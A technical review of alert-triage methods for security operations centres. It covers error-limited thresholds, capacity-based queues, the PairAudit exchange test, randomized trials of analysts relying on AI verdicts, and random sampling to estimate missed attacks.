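With 98 calibration threats and a limit of 1%, k is 0.99, which rounds down to zero, so no score can serve as the lower threshold. In such cases the dual-threshold system switches off automatic closing or escalation and leaves those alerts to people. The steps above need at least 99 threats for a limit of 1% and at least 999 for a limit of 0.1%.

A team that wants confidence in its particular thresholds, not just a good average, needs more labels. Han and colleagues give the minimum for each class as

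minimum labels = log(δ / 2K) / log(1 − limit), rounded up

where K is the number of classes and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. For two classes, a 1% limit and a 5% chance of failure, the minimum is 437 labels per class. With fewer, the method can still keep its guarantee, but only by treating "malicious" as possible for every alert, so the system can't close anything.

Few SOCs have hundreds of independent examples of successful attacks, even if they have hundreds of malicious alerts, because many of those alerts can come from a single intrusion.

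Refusing to automate can also be right when there are enough data but the model isn't good enough. In *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings*, Hanad, Acheli and colleagues (2026) tried to limit the share of unstable predictions among those their system accepted. In the main setting, no threshold met a limit of 5% or 10%, so the system accepted nothing. At a limit of 15%, it accepted 16.3% of the test cases.

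### An attack family missing from the calibration data

Kisielewicz and colleagues tested whether the guarantee holds against new attacks. They inserted attack strings into real web requests and held out one of seven attack families at a time from training and calibration. The limits were 5% for closing an attack and 1% for raising an alarm on or escalating a benign request that the rule recognised as unusual. ModernBERT, a language model they fine-tuned as a detector, closed 1.2% of attacks from the known families. When they held out path traversal, which tricks a server into revealing files outside the intended folder, it closed 65% of those attacks.

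The 5% limit on missed attacks did not affect that result. ModernBERT separated the known attacks from benign requests so well that the upper threshold fell below the lower one. The rule then closed every request except those that scored higher than 99% of benign ones.

A cost-based rule would still have closed many of the held-out path traversal attacks. Across ten training runs, ModernBERT gave between 37% and 60% of them a probability below 0.05 of being attacks, assuming attacks and benign requests are equally common. If only 0.1% of requests are attacks, that probability falls below 0.00006, far below the closing threshold of 0.002.

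Jev, a commercial model that the researchers did not train on their own data, closed at most 2.5% of any held-out attack family. Its developer has not disclosed its training data, which may have included these well-known attacks, so the result doesn't show that such a model would do equally well on a completely new technique.

### The chance that a threat is closed and the share of closed alerts that are threats

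The share of attacks that the classifier closes is easy to confuse with the share of closed events that are attacks. In the 100,000-event example, the classifier closes 5 of 100 attacks, or 5%. Those 5 attacks are among 98,906 closed events, so only 0.005% of closed events are attacks.

| Case | Chance that an attack is closed | Share of closed events that are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier in the 100,000-event example | 5% | 0.005% |
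| Same classifier, 1,000 attacks instead of 100 | 5% | 0.05% |
| Program that closes every event, 100 attacks | 100% | 0.1% |
| ModernBERT, ten million web requests, 10,000 of them held-out path traversal | 65% | about 0.07% |

The dual-threshold method limits the first rate. A limit on the second can sound strict but still permit a useless system. For instance, a rule that at most 0.2% of closed events may be attacks would allow a program to close every event in the example. The closing threshold of 0.002 has the same weakness if the team treats it as a limit on missed attacks. It ensures that closing each event costs less than reviewing it, but doesn't limit the share of attacks that get through.

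Deng's procedure for payments limits the share of frauds among approved cases, which is equivalent to the second rate. The limit was 2% for a synthetic set of account applications, but only 1.3% of the applications in the test period were fraudulent. Approving every application would have met the limit, so the procedure unsurprisingly automated 99.3% of decisions.

Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, discusses another rate that can mislead, the share of all alerts that the system both automates and gets wrong:

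automated errors among all alerts = share automated × error rate among automated alerts

If automated errors are measured as a share of all alerts, a system that automates nothing has an error rate of zero, and one that automates 1% of alerts and gets them all wrong still meets a 1% limit. Li therefore also requires the system to automate a minimum share of alerts. If automated errors make up at most 1% of all alerts and the system automates at least half of all alerts, at most 2% of its automated decisions can be wrong.

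### Thresholds set by review capacity

The simplest method needs neither costs nor labels. In *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data*, Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2026) set the threshold from recent scores so that the expected number of alerts matches the number analysts can review, and they recalculate it when the scores drift. If analysts can review 500 of the 100,000 events in a period, the threshold is the score that 0.5% of recent events exceeded.

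A threshold set by review capacity controls the amount of work but not the errors. If 1,000 attacks arrive in a day and analysts review exactly 500 events, at least 500 attacks go unreviewed. If only 10 attacks arrive, at least 490 of the reviews are of benign events. Analysts can't tell from the threshold which kind of day it is. The threshold also can't correct a poor ranking. In a small test on real login data, Ghantasala and colleagues found that their anomaly detector ranked attacks less well than two simple baselines did.

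*Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) compared three models on 74,909 alerts that SOC analysts had labelled. With a queue of 10,487 alerts, the share of benign alerts was 4% for an isolation forest (which looks for unusual cases), 14% for an autoencoder and 50% for a model trained by reinforcement learning. Error rates can therefore differ widely between models at the same review capacity.

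However, the alerts had only 503 distinct combinations of the features that the first two models used, so thousands of alerts had tied scores. When Ghifiardi and Rachman ranked groups of identical alerts instead of single alerts, the order of the models changed. The reinforcement-learning model had no benign alerts in its top 32 groups, while the isolation forest had 4%. A SOC that sets its threshold by capacity needs a rule for ties. Kisielewicz and colleagues break ties with a fixed calculation on the text of each request, which keeps the workload exactly on target but makes the choice among tied cases arbitrary.

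Matching the average workload isn't enough either. In one of Deng's payment datasets, people had to review 24.1% of events on average, but more than 30% in 8.8% of the periods tested. In AURORA's replay of Android malware, thresholds meant to produce 400 reviews a month typically missed that target by 148 reviews.

A review is also worth less when it comes late. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulated fraud on Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system. A bank can hold a suspicious payment for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, and then the payment goes through. Under one fixed rule, 52% of alerts expired before anyone reviewed them. Scheduling the same number of staff hours to match the arrival of alerts reduced this to 2%. With the normal team, a fixed rule that also blocked the most suspicious payments did better than a rule that took account of the queue, but it lost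 that advantage when the team was half the size. These results come from a simulation with an assumed cost for wrong blocks, but they show why a cost-based rule should not count on every case sent to review being reviewed.

If the thresholds send more events to review than the team can handle, it can raise the review cost used to set them until the queue fits. For example, if a review really costs 2, the team might set the cost at 10, then close events with probabilities below 0.01 and block those above 0.80. The higher cost also helps the team estimate the value of extra capacity. Closing an event with a probability just below 0.01 loses almost 10 on average, so reviewing it at the real cost of 2 would save nearly 8.

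### How drift affects each approach

Changes in traffic affect cost-based thresholds, error-rate limits and capacity-based thresholds differently. If attacks become ten times as common, an event with a stated attack probability of 0.001 may have a true probability of about 0.01. A cost-based rule will keep closing it until someone updates the probabilities. The error-rate limit still holds if the attacks look the same as before, but the system now misses ten times as many of them. A capacity-based threshold keeps the workload steady, but the same number of reviews has to cover more attacks.

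| | Cost-based thresholds | Error-rate limits | Review capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the team needs | Costs and accurate probabilities for current traffic | Enough labelled threats and benign alerts that are exchangeable with new ones | Recent scores and the number of reviews available |
| What the method controls | Expected cost of each decision | Average chance of closing a threat or automatically escalating a benign alert | Approximate number of reviews |
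| What remains uncontrolled | Workload and the share of attacks missed | Workload, losses and the share of closed alerts that are threats | Losses and both error rates |
| Attacks become more common but look the same | Closes events that now deserve review | Keeps its limits but misses more attacks | Leaves more attacks unreviewed |
| A new attack resembles benign activity | Closes it because the expected loss appears small | Can exceed the miss limit without warning | Leaves it below the threshold while the workload looks normal |
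| Harmless new activity looks suspicious | Causes more reviews and wrong blocks | Can exceed the limit for benign alerts | Fills the queue and pushes out real attacks |

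## Choosing cases for analysts and showing them the evidence

Thresholds and budgets determine how many cases analysts review. How many errors they correct also depends on which cases they get and what they see in each one. Analysts can't correct a missed attack that never enters the queue, and they may not correct one if they see that the classifier labeled it benign.

### Confident mistakes stay outside the queue

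A review queue usually starts with the decisions the classifier is least sure of and ends when the analysts run out of time. Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 decisions, 60 of them wrong, and analysts can review 100. If the 100 least certain decisions contain 40 of the errors, the queue looks excellent because 40% of reviews find a mistake. The other 20 errors are silent failures that don't show up in the review results. If the same attack returns, the classifier will probably label it benign with high confidence again, and it will stay out of the queue.

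Overall performance figures can also hide missed attacks. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of detectors on attack families held out of training. The detection rate fell to zero, but the F1 score, weighted by class size, stayed above 0.998 because nearly all the traffic was benign. In a replay of 703,000 network flows, a fixed threshold caught only 8% of attacks, yet a randomly chosen attack still scored higher than a randomly chosen benign flow about 85% of the time. Many of the missed attacks may therefore have been among the highest-scoring closed events, where a reviewer could have found them, but the detection rate alone can't show whether they were.

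Analysts' time is fixed, so each case added from elsewhere pushes another out of their queue. A swap corrects an extra error only if the classifier was wrong about the added case and right about the one it replaces. A new suspicion score can therefore be quite good at finding errors and still make the queue worse. For example, if the classifier was wrong about 10% of the added cases but 30% of the cases they replace, 100 swaps lose 20 corrections.

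### How PairAudit looks for overlooked errors

*PAIRAUDIT* (Tao and Jiang, 2026) describes a method that proposes such a swap and tests it on a few cases before committing to the rest. The method leaves the classifier unchanged, but it needs a graph in which each event is a node linked to related events, such as those that share an address or have similar measurements.

The method first describes each event by a pattern made up of the classifier's prediction for it and the average prediction for its neighbours. With two classes, this pattern is two numbers, the log-odds of each prediction. If the classifier gives an event a 2% chance of being malicious but its neighbours average 70%, the pattern is unusual, even if the event itself looks normal.

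Some harmless events do differ from their neighbours, though. A shared server may connect to many infected machines and still be clean. PairAudit therefore learns several familiar patterns for each class from labelled past cases, each as a cloud of points (a Gaussian distribution). It then decides how much weight to give each cloud according to the event's own features:

density = sum over familiar patterns of (weight for an event with these features × density of that pattern at this point)

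Suppose an event disagrees with its neighbours. Its density is 0.001 under the common benign pattern, in which neighbours agree, and 0.5 under the shared-server pattern. If the shared-server pattern has a weight of 2%, its share among benign events in general, the weighted total density is about 0.011. If the event has the features of a server and the weight rises to 60%, the total is about 0.30, so the disagreement is far less surprising. The features change only the weights, so a server event that fits none of the benign patterns still gets a low density.

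PairAudit calculates this density for the class the classifier chose, then ranks the event's surprise against that of labelled validation cases in the same class, much as credibility ranks strangeness. Neither step requires labels for the new attack.

The next step is a proposed exchange between the ordinary queue of least certain cases and the cases outside it. The method selects the most surprising cases outside the queue, enough to fill a third of it. In the main experiments, Tao and Jiang gave priority to events that the classifier called benign, because they were looking for missed attacks. The selected cases would replace those in the queue that rank lowest by the same rule, so predicted attacks would be removed first.

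### Testing the exchange in pairs

PairAudit matches each case that would enter the queue with one it would replace. Analysts review the pairs in random order and give each case an ordinary label. A pair counts as a win if the classifier was wrong only about the incoming case, a loss if it was wrong only about the queued case, and a tie otherwise.

After a batch of pairs is reviewed, a statistical model estimates the probability that the newcomers in the unreviewed pairs contain more errors than their partners. If that probability is at least 0.95 and at least three reviewed pairs were not ties, the method adopts the rest of the exchange. If the probability is below 0.05, the method rejects the rest. Otherwise it reviews more pairs, checking again after about 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% of the budget, and rejects the rest if the last check is still inconclusive.

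With a budget of 1,000 reviews, the proposed exchange covers 333 cases, and the first check comes after 25 pairs. If four pairs are wins and the rest are ties, the probability is about 0.98 and the method adopts the exchange. If there are four wins, one loss and the rest are ties, the probability is about 0.90 and the reviews continue. These probabilities apply only to the remaining swaps and depend on the model's assumptions, so meeting the 0.95 threshold is not a guarantee.

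The 50 labels count towards the budget. In the original queue, the 25 partners were due for review anyway, but the 25 newcomers were not, so 25 other cases drop off the end. The change in the number of corrected errors is

gain = errors among the reviewed newcomers − errors among the cases that dropped off + (if adopted) errors among the remaining newcomers − errors among their partners

Suppose there were 4 errors among the 25 newcomers and 2 among the 25 dropped cases. Suppose also that the remaining 308 pairs contain 60 errors among the newcomers and 15 among their partners. The gain is then 4 − 2 + 60 − 15 = 47 more corrections from the same 1,000 reviews.

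Now suppose the suspicion score is useless. None of the 25 newcomers are errors, but 5 of their partners are. The remaining pairs contain 3 errors among the newcomers and 40 among their partners. The method rejects the exchange, so the team loses only the 2 errors that dropped off. If the exchange had been adopted, the team would have lost 39 corrections.

### Results on four hidden attacks

Tao and Jiang left one attack type out of training in each of four public datasets, then compared PairAudit with reviewing the least certain cases first. The review budget was always 10% of the events. Each row of the table shows the average over 3 to 20 trained detectors.

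| Hidden attack (dataset) | Errors corrected, least certain first | Errors corrected, PairAudit | Change on hidden attack | Change on everything else | Budget used before deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzers (UNSW-NB15) | 225 | 328 | +106 | −3 | 5.7% |
| Hulk, a flood of web requests (CICIDS2017) | 1,098 | 1,887 | +831 | −41 | 5.0% |
| Ransom denial of service (X-IIoTID) | 440 | 781 | +461 | −121 | 5.1% |
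| Cross-site scripting (TON-IoT) | 383 | 463 | +102 | −22 | 6.9% |

The queue corrected 21% to 77% more errors. All of the net gain came from the hidden attacks, since corrections on familiar cases fell in every row. Fuzzers are an encouraging example because Alalawi's detector missed 60% of them when it had not been trained on them.

The neighbours contributed less than the method's design might suggest. When Tao and Jiang scored events without the neighbours' predictions, the gain on Fuzzers fell only from 103 to 98, and the gain on the ransom attack rose from 340 to 354. The neighbours were essential only on cross-site scripting, where removing them turned an 80-error gain into a 40-error loss. Some of the benefit may come from giving priority to events the classifier called benign, but PairAudit did better than that priority alone on the two datasets where Tao and Jiang compared them.

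The Trust Score, which compares distances to known cases, corrected more errors than PairAudit on two of the four datasets. It corrected 887 more than the ordinary queue on Hulk and 167 more on cross-site scripting. On the other two datasets, it did worse than the ordinary queue. A team wouldn't know in advance which result to expect on its own data, and this is the best argument for testing an exchange in pairs, whichever score is used to propose it.

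The pair test accepted the exchange in all 21,600 runs on the four security tasks, so those tasks never showed it preventing a loss. The runs are 600 random review orders for each of 36 detectors, not 21,600 separate attacks. The evidence for refusal comes from a coauthorship network of physicists, where the test rejected the exchange after 66 labels in all 1,800 runs. The queue with the test corrected 23 fewer errors than the original queue, whereas adopting the exchange without a test would have corrected 257 fewer.

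### Rare attacks and unequal errors

No analysts took part in these experiments. The program supplied the dataset's label for each event the method selected, so every review was correct and took the same time. Tao and Jiang selected the four tasks after the fact, and the hidden attacks were very common, making up 5,000 of the 14,187 events in X-IIoTID. In a test where only 1% of events belonged to the hidden attack, PairAudit still gained 59 corrections on average, 20 of them on that attack, but it used 9.8% of the budget before deciding.

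A SOC has far fewer missed attacks to find. The classifier in the 100,000-event example misses 5 a day. Even if a very good suspicion score placed all 5 among 333 newcomers, the first 25 pairs would contain fewer than one of them on average. The test would probably stay inconclusive for a long time, and each further pair would displace another case from the end of the queue. Pooling results over several weeks might help, though the experiments did not include that.

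PairAudit also counts a missed attack and a false alarm equally. Suppose an exchange removes 20 uncertain alerts, all of them false alarms, and adds 20 closed events, of which 2 are attacks. PairAudit would count this as a loss of 18 corrections, even though the team gains $1,000 at the earlier costs of $1,000 for a missed attack and $50 for a wrong block. Since more than nine in ten alerts in the example are false, a SOC that used the published rule could easily refuse an exchange that would have found attacks. To avoid this, the SOC would need to weight wins and losses by cost, which also means changing the statistical model.

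### Few studies use a working SOC

The assumption that reviewers are always right is harder to fix, because researchers have rarely measured what analysts do with a classifier's output. Ndichu and colleagues found that only 9 of the 87 core studies in their May 2026 survey used real SOC alerts or an operational deployment. The other 78 relied on public benchmarks, simulations or limited data. Of the nine, six were peer-reviewed tests of a system and one was the measurement of alerts at the supercomputing centre. The other two were a trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot and a field study of analysts using GPT-4, both of which Ndichu and colleagues rate as weaker evidence. The Copilot trial used staged attacks in a test environment, so counting it among the nine is generous.

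Most of the systems tested on real alerts aimed to reduce the number analysts have to read. DeepCASE, for example, groups similar sequences of events so an analyst can label a whole group at once. Ndichu and colleagues list its workload reduction as 90.5%. Another system halved the number of false alarms in a company's logs.

In *Exploiting Time and Subject Locality for Fast, Efficient, and Understandable Alert Triage*, Kavaler, Hudson and Bierma studied 610,757 alerts from Sandia National Laboratories, of which analysts had promoted 31,349 (5%) for further attention. Promotions came in bursts, and analysts often promoted a whole batch of alerts from one detection rule together. In the simplest practical method, analysts label every second alert from each rule, and the method copies each label to the next alert from that rule. This halves the number of alerts analysts read and, according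 to the paper, still identifies 97.2% of promoted alerts.

But that figure includes the alerts the analysts labelled themselves, which count as correct by definition. The method missed 883 promoted alerts. If about half of all promoted alerts received a copied label, it missed around 5.6% of those, twice the rate that the figure implies. A lone attack alert that arrives when the program is due to copy a label gets the label of the harmless alert before it. The study also treats every analyst's label as correct, so it measures how well the rule reproduces analysts' decisions, including their mistakes.

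### A trial with 167 analysts

The best evidence on how analysts respond to a machine's verdict comes from phishing. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft product that judges emails reported by employees. Bono works for Microsoft, but the design is informative. It randomly divided 167 professional security analysts into three groups, each analyst with a queue of 25 emails:

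- 52 analysts saw the emails in random order with no mention of AI.
- 56 saw the emails that the agent called malicious first, along with its verdicts and short reasons. They also learned that its "malicious" verdicts were about 80% correct and its "not malicious" verdicts about 95%.
- 59 saw the emails in the agent's order but without any sign of AI.

The emails were real, and the agent had judged all 93 in the collection correctly, so Bono created some mistakes by reversing verdicts and attaching plausible reasons taken from other emails. Every queue contained one wrong verdict of each kind. The table compares the first two groups.

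| Email and agent's verdict | Analysts wrong, with the agent | Analysts wrong, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent right | 12% | 18% |
| Malicious, agent said "not malicious" | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, agent right | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, agent said "malicious" | 54% | 48% |

Analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict missed the attack nearly three times as often as analysts who saw no verdict. The same group raised far fewer false alarms on harmless emails. Chance would not easily explain either difference. Analysts received correct figures for the agent's accuracy on their queues, but this did not prevent the extra misses.

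Bono concludes that analysts do not rubber-stamp "malicious" verdicts, because the differences in the first and last rows are not statistically significant. That conclusion is too strong for the last row. Each analyst saw only one such email, so the six-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −13 to +25 points, which is consistent with a considerable amount of rubber-stamping.

Another limitation of the trial is that the order of the emails, rather than the displayed verdict, may have caused some or all of the extra misses. In the group with the agent, the email it wrongly cleared always came after the five it called malicious, while the control group saw that email at a random point. A comparison with the third group, which saw the same order without the verdicts, could separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't report that group's error rates for these emails.

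Showing analysts an agent's wrong verdict can remove over a third of the benefit of PairAudit or any other method that searches for silent failures. If such a method brought 100 missed attacks into the queue, then at the error rates in the trial, analysts would recognise 83 of them without the agent's help but only 54 if they saw its verdict of "not malicious".

### Speed and correctness are separate results

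The phishing trial's headline result is that analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Bono calculated this figure for a policy in which the agent closes every email it considers harmless and analysts see only the rest, so it does not measure how much faster they worked. The calculation used emails on which the agent made no mistakes. The factor was 3.1 when the calculation instead assumed that the agent found 80% of malicious emails, that 80% of its "malicious" verdicts were right, and that 20% of emails were malicious. In both cases, 83% of the gain came from not reviewing cleared emails and 17% from the verdicts and reasons. Analysts who reviewed the full queue with the agent finished 11% sooner, which could easily be chance.

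Human review of emails the agent clears can be valuable if reviewers don't see the agent's verdict first. Analysts in the control group, who weren't shown the verdict, caught 83% of the attacks the agent had cleared. Bono argues that analysts should skip cleared emails because they mostly agree with the agent anyway, but that policy would have closed all of these attacks unseen.

*Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security Whitepaper* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) tested a general assistant built into Microsoft's security software. Participants investigated two staged attacks, and half of the participants had the assistant.

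| | 147 professionals | 149 novices |
|---|---|---|
| Score out of 15, with and without the assistant | 9.74 and 9.07 | 9.67 and 7.15 |
| Time saved overall, at equal accuracy | 23.1% | 25.9% |
| Time saved when choosing a response | −26.3% (slower) | 19.2% (could be chance) |
| Key facts in a written summary, out of 15 | 6.95 and 4.67 | 10.61 and 5.89 |

Professionals became much faster but only 7% more accurate, while novices improved by 35%. (The survey by Ndichu and colleagues mistakenly lists the 7% as the novices' result.) The time savings are based on estimates of how long the control group would have needed to reach the same accuracy. Professionals were slower with the assistant on the response task, perhaps because it often took over 20 seconds to open and the task was short. Novices with the assistant outscored professionals without it, probably more because of the test than the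 novices' ability. The white paper acknowledges that its tasks closely matched what the assistant could do.

The summaries are the weakest evidence of correctness. Participants could paste in the assistant's text, and a language model counted how many of 15 expected facts appeared. The score did not account for false statements, so a summary with ten expected facts and three invented ones would have scored ten. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or got facts wrong. Summaries that analysts wrote with the model could reduce effort and were easier to read.

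Users' impressions cannot replace either measurement. Novices in the Copilot trial believed the assistant had saved them 38 minutes on average, but the control group took only 5 minutes longer, partly because many of its members gave up.

### Analysts' use of evidence and explanations

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at one security company sent to GPT-4 over ten months, without being told what to use it for. According to the survey, 31% of the queries were about understanding or writing commands and 22% were about writing and editing text. CSIRO, the Australian research agency behind the study, reports that analysts preferred evidence and context that supported their own decisions. The study shows what analysts wanted, but whether the answers led to better verdicts can't be determined from query logs.

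*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports similar preferences from interviews with 25 practitioners at 17 organisations. Most wanted help with triage rather than automation. As they handed more work to language models, their worry shifted from false alarms to attacks missed through over-reliance, the kind of error that increased in the phishing trial. One SOC manager described a model that kept flagging nightly backups as suspected data theft because it had no information about the organisation's schedule. These findings are practitioners' perceptions, and the interviewers had presented over-reliance as one of five risks to discuss.

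There is little evidence that good explanations protect analysts from wrong verdicts. In the phishing trial, the wrong verdicts came with plausible reasons, and analysts still missed more attacks. Readers' approval of explanations is also a poor guide to a system's accuracy. Ndichu and colleagues describe LogPrompt, a system that interprets computer logs. Six experts rated its explanations between 4.19 and 4.50 out of 5 for usefulness and readability, but in a separate test its F1 score for detecting anomalies was at most 0.45. The survey also notes that explanations often sit outside the tools analysts work in, use terms that don't correspond to security concepts, and slow down live investigations.

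There is even less evidence that showing a confidence score helps. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* reports that few studies have examined how such signals affect escalation. In the phishing trial, everyone who saw the agent's verdicts also received accuracy figures, so the trial can't separate the effect of the figures from that of the verdicts.

A SOC could collect some of this evidence itself. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) logs each time a participant changes an initial judgement after reading an explanation. Such a log becomes much more useful once labels arrive, because the team can then tell which changes corrected an error and which introduced one.

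### Contents of a review screen

An analyst reviewing a case needs to know what the classifier decided, how often such decisions are wrong, and what it had no way of knowing. For one of the backup alerts from the earlier example, the screen might contain:

- **Verdict:** closed as benign.
- **Score:** 0.02. Of 1,000 past alerts with this score, 20 were attacks. The labels run to the end of March and may not cover new methods.
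- **Evidence for benign:** the account, the server and the hour are all usual.
- **Evidence for malicious:** the account copied three times as much data as on a typical night.
- **Not checked:** which program started the copying, and whether a backup was scheduled. A search for the account's recent logins returned no records.

The score needs an explanation of what it measures because "0.02" alone could be a calibrated probability, an uncorrected model output or a credibility rank. The date shows how old the comparison is. The evidence should be records the analyst can open, since a list of influential features may not reflect how the model classified the case.

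The last item is probably the most useful for silent failures. An attack that imitates a backup produces plenty of evidence for "benign", and an analyst who reads only that evidence will reach the classifier's conclusion. The unchecked items point the analyst to records that could distinguish an attack from a real backup. In the tests by Tsegai and colleagues, a language model that found no records often closed the alert anyway. An analyst could make the same mistake if the screen doesn't distinguish "searched and found nothing suspicious" from "found no records".

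### When to hide the verdict

The phishing results suggest asking analysts for a first judgement before showing them the classifier's verdict. Analysts could then change their decision, and the system would record both answers. The drawback is that analysts working without the agent wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless emails it had cleared, compared with 14% for analysts working with it. Seeing the verdict may lead analysts to correct some of these errors, but the trial did not test this two-step procedure.

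Whether to hide it depends on how many attacks the queue contains. Let q be the share of cleared cases that are really malicious. In the trial, seeing the verdict reduced false alarms by 21 percentage points among harmless emails and increased misses by 29 points among malicious ones. If those effects carry over, hiding the verdict is worthwhile when

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm > 0.21 × (1 − q) / (0.29 × q)

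| Attacks among the cleared cases in the queue | Hide the verdict if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 144 false alarms |
| 1 in 20 (as in the trial) | 14 false alarms |
| 1 in 5 | 3 false alarms |

Showing analysts the classifier's verdict may be sensible in an ordinary queue of low-risk cases, but hiding it is usually better in a queue that a team has filled with suspected silent failures. Hiding it is also better for the random checks used to measure the classifier's error rate, because a reviewer who copies the verdict makes the classifier look more accurate than it is. When an attack may be in progress and analysts need to act within minutes, the screen should show everything immediately.

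The team has to hide the classifier's verdict and score for every case in a mixed queue and shuffle the order, while leaving the evidence for both sides visible. Even if the words "closed as benign" are hidden, analysts can infer the verdict from a score of 0.02 or from a queue with all the predicted attacks at the top. If the screen hides only benign verdicts, a blank space means "benign". *ContextBuddy* (2025) goes further by presenting evidence for and against each type of attack without recommending an answer. It warns that delaying a recommendation can cause the opposite problem, in which experienced analysts ignore good advice.

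Much of this advice is inference from studies that tested something slightly different.

| Advice | Status |
|---|---|
| Review predicted attacks first | Tested with analysts on phishing emails, in a vendor's trial |
| Replace part of an uncertainty queue after a paired test | Tested on public datasets with perfect simulated reviewers |
| Have analysts work on summaries with the model instead of accepting automatic ones | Tested with 18 analysts on real incidents |
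| Show evidence for and against | Fits analysts' stated preferences; inference as regards fewer errors |
| Give the score's meaning and the age of its labels | Inference |
| List what nobody checked | Inference from errors made by language models |
| Hide the verdict until the analyst has judged | Inference from the phishing trial, which also changed the order of the emails |

A team could test the last item by planting simulated attacks that the classifier calls benign and showing analysts its verdict on a random half of them. If the analysts' true miss rates in the two halves were 17% and 46%, about 40 planted cases in each half would usually be enough to detect the difference. Few SOCs will find 80 real missed attacks, but their security testers could stage that many.

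## Using random checks and late labels to decide what may be automated

Reliability scores and review queues help analysts find errors, but a team can't use them to estimate how many attacks remain among the events nobody reads. For that estimate, analysts have to investigate some closed events that no score recommended. A random check is a case the team picks by chance, with a known probability, regardless of its score. A few hundred random checks can put an upper limit on an error rate, which no amount of unlabelled data can do.

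### How many checks a limit needs

Suppose a share r of closed events are attacks. One random check finds a benign event with probability 1 − r, and n independent checks all find benign events with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. If that probability is below 5%, a run of n benign results is good evidence that the attack rate is lower than r. Setting it to 0.05 and solving for n gives

checks needed = log(0.05) / log(1 − limit), rounded up

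For a limit of 2%, this is 2.996 / 0.0202, or 148.3, so the team needs 149 checks.

| Limit on the share of closed events that are attacks | Checks needed at 95% confidence, if none finds an attack |
|---|---|
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The total number of closed events hardly matters. A sample of 149 supports the same limit for a million events as for ten thousand.

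If one check finds an attack, the team needs 236 checks instead of 149 to support the 2% limit. But it has to choose the number in advance. If it plans 149 checks, finds one attack and then continues to 236, the chance of wrongly accepting an attack rate of 2% rises from 5% to about 7.5%.

The calculation also assumes that analysts recognise every attack they check. If they recognise only 85%, then 149 clean checks support a limit of 2% / 0.85, or about 2.4%. In the phishing trial, analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict missed 46% of the attacks, a miss rate that would raise the limit to 3.7%. Checks that end without a clear answer can't count as benign, and a cautious team counts them as errors.

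### The cost when attacks are rare

In the example of 100,000 events, the classifier closes 98,906, and 5 of those are attacks. Random checks of the closed events would therefore find an average of about one missed attack per 19,800 checks. A team that makes 100 checks a day would wait more than six months, on average, to find the first one.

The same team could check 2,995 closed events in a month, find no attacks, and conclude that at most 0.1% of closed events are attacks. But 0.1% of the 98,906 events closed each day is 99 missed attacks. Since the classifier detects 95 attacks a day, its detection rate might be as low as 49%. To show that the detection rate is at least 90%, the team would need about 28,000 checks that find no attacks. At the true rate of 5 missed attacks a day, a sample of that size would include at least one attack about three times in four, so even this fairly good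 classifier would usually fail the test.

Random checks take much less work when they are used to find out whether something has gone badly wrong in a small group. The recorded data were consistent with the 1,000 alerts about the backup account being all harmless or all attacks. If even a tenth of them are attacks, 30 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

### Why other labels do not replace a random sample

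Labels from escalated cases cover only the events the classifier flagged, so they omit the attacks it missed. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Prati and de Faria (2026) measured how much such selection can matter in simulated credit decisions. Every approved applicant had a known outcome, but only a random fraction of the rejected ones did. The detection rate calculated from the available labels was 0.43 too low because most of the correctly rejected applicants had no label. In a SOC, analysts label the flagged events instead, so the detection rate looks too high.

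Weighting each labelled case by one divided by its chance of getting a label reduced the average error to −0.03. In another run, that chance also depended on the true outcome, but the weights ignored this, and the estimated detection rate was 0.23 too high. A team that selects cases for labelling by random draw sets the chance itself, so it knows the correct weight. If analysts choose "typical" cases by hand, someone has to guess the weight afterwards, and the guess may be wrong in the same way.

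Checking only the alerts on which several models disagree has a similar gap. The five triage approaches that Tsegai and colleagues compared all closed the same 905 alerts, 26 of which were attacks. Checking disagreements would have found none of the 26, while randomly checking about 100 of the 905 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. Random selection is also harder to evade, because an attacker who knows how the SOC chooses cases for review still can't predict which ones will be selected.

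When a payment company blocks a transaction, it can't see whether the payment would have led to a complaint. In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, a talk about fraud detection at the payment company Stripe, Manapat recommends adding randomness to the live system to evaluate the current model and to get unbiased training data for the next one. For blocked payments, that means letting some through and accepting some fraud. A SOC can often avoid a similar risk by investigating a blocked file without releasing it.

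### Checking suspicious events more often

The selection probability has to be known, but it doesn't have to be the same for every event. A team can check suspicious events more often and correct for this when it estimates the total:

estimated missed attacks = sum, over the attacks found, of 1 / (probability that the team would check that event)

Suppose a suspicion score picks out 1,000 of the 98,906 closed events, including 3 of the 5 missed attacks. The team checks 500 events in that group and 500 of the other 97,906. On average, it finds 1.5 attacks a day in the suspicious group, whereas 1,000 checks spread evenly over all closed events would find one attack every 20 days.

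Each attack found in the suspicious group counts as 2, because the team checked half of that group. Each attack found among the other events counts as 196, because the team checked 1 in 196 of them. On average, this gives an estimate of 3 missed attacks a day in the suspicious group and 2 among the other events, which matches the true total of 5. Without weights, the team would apply the 0.15% attack rate in its checks to all the events and conclude that it had missed about 150 attacks a day.

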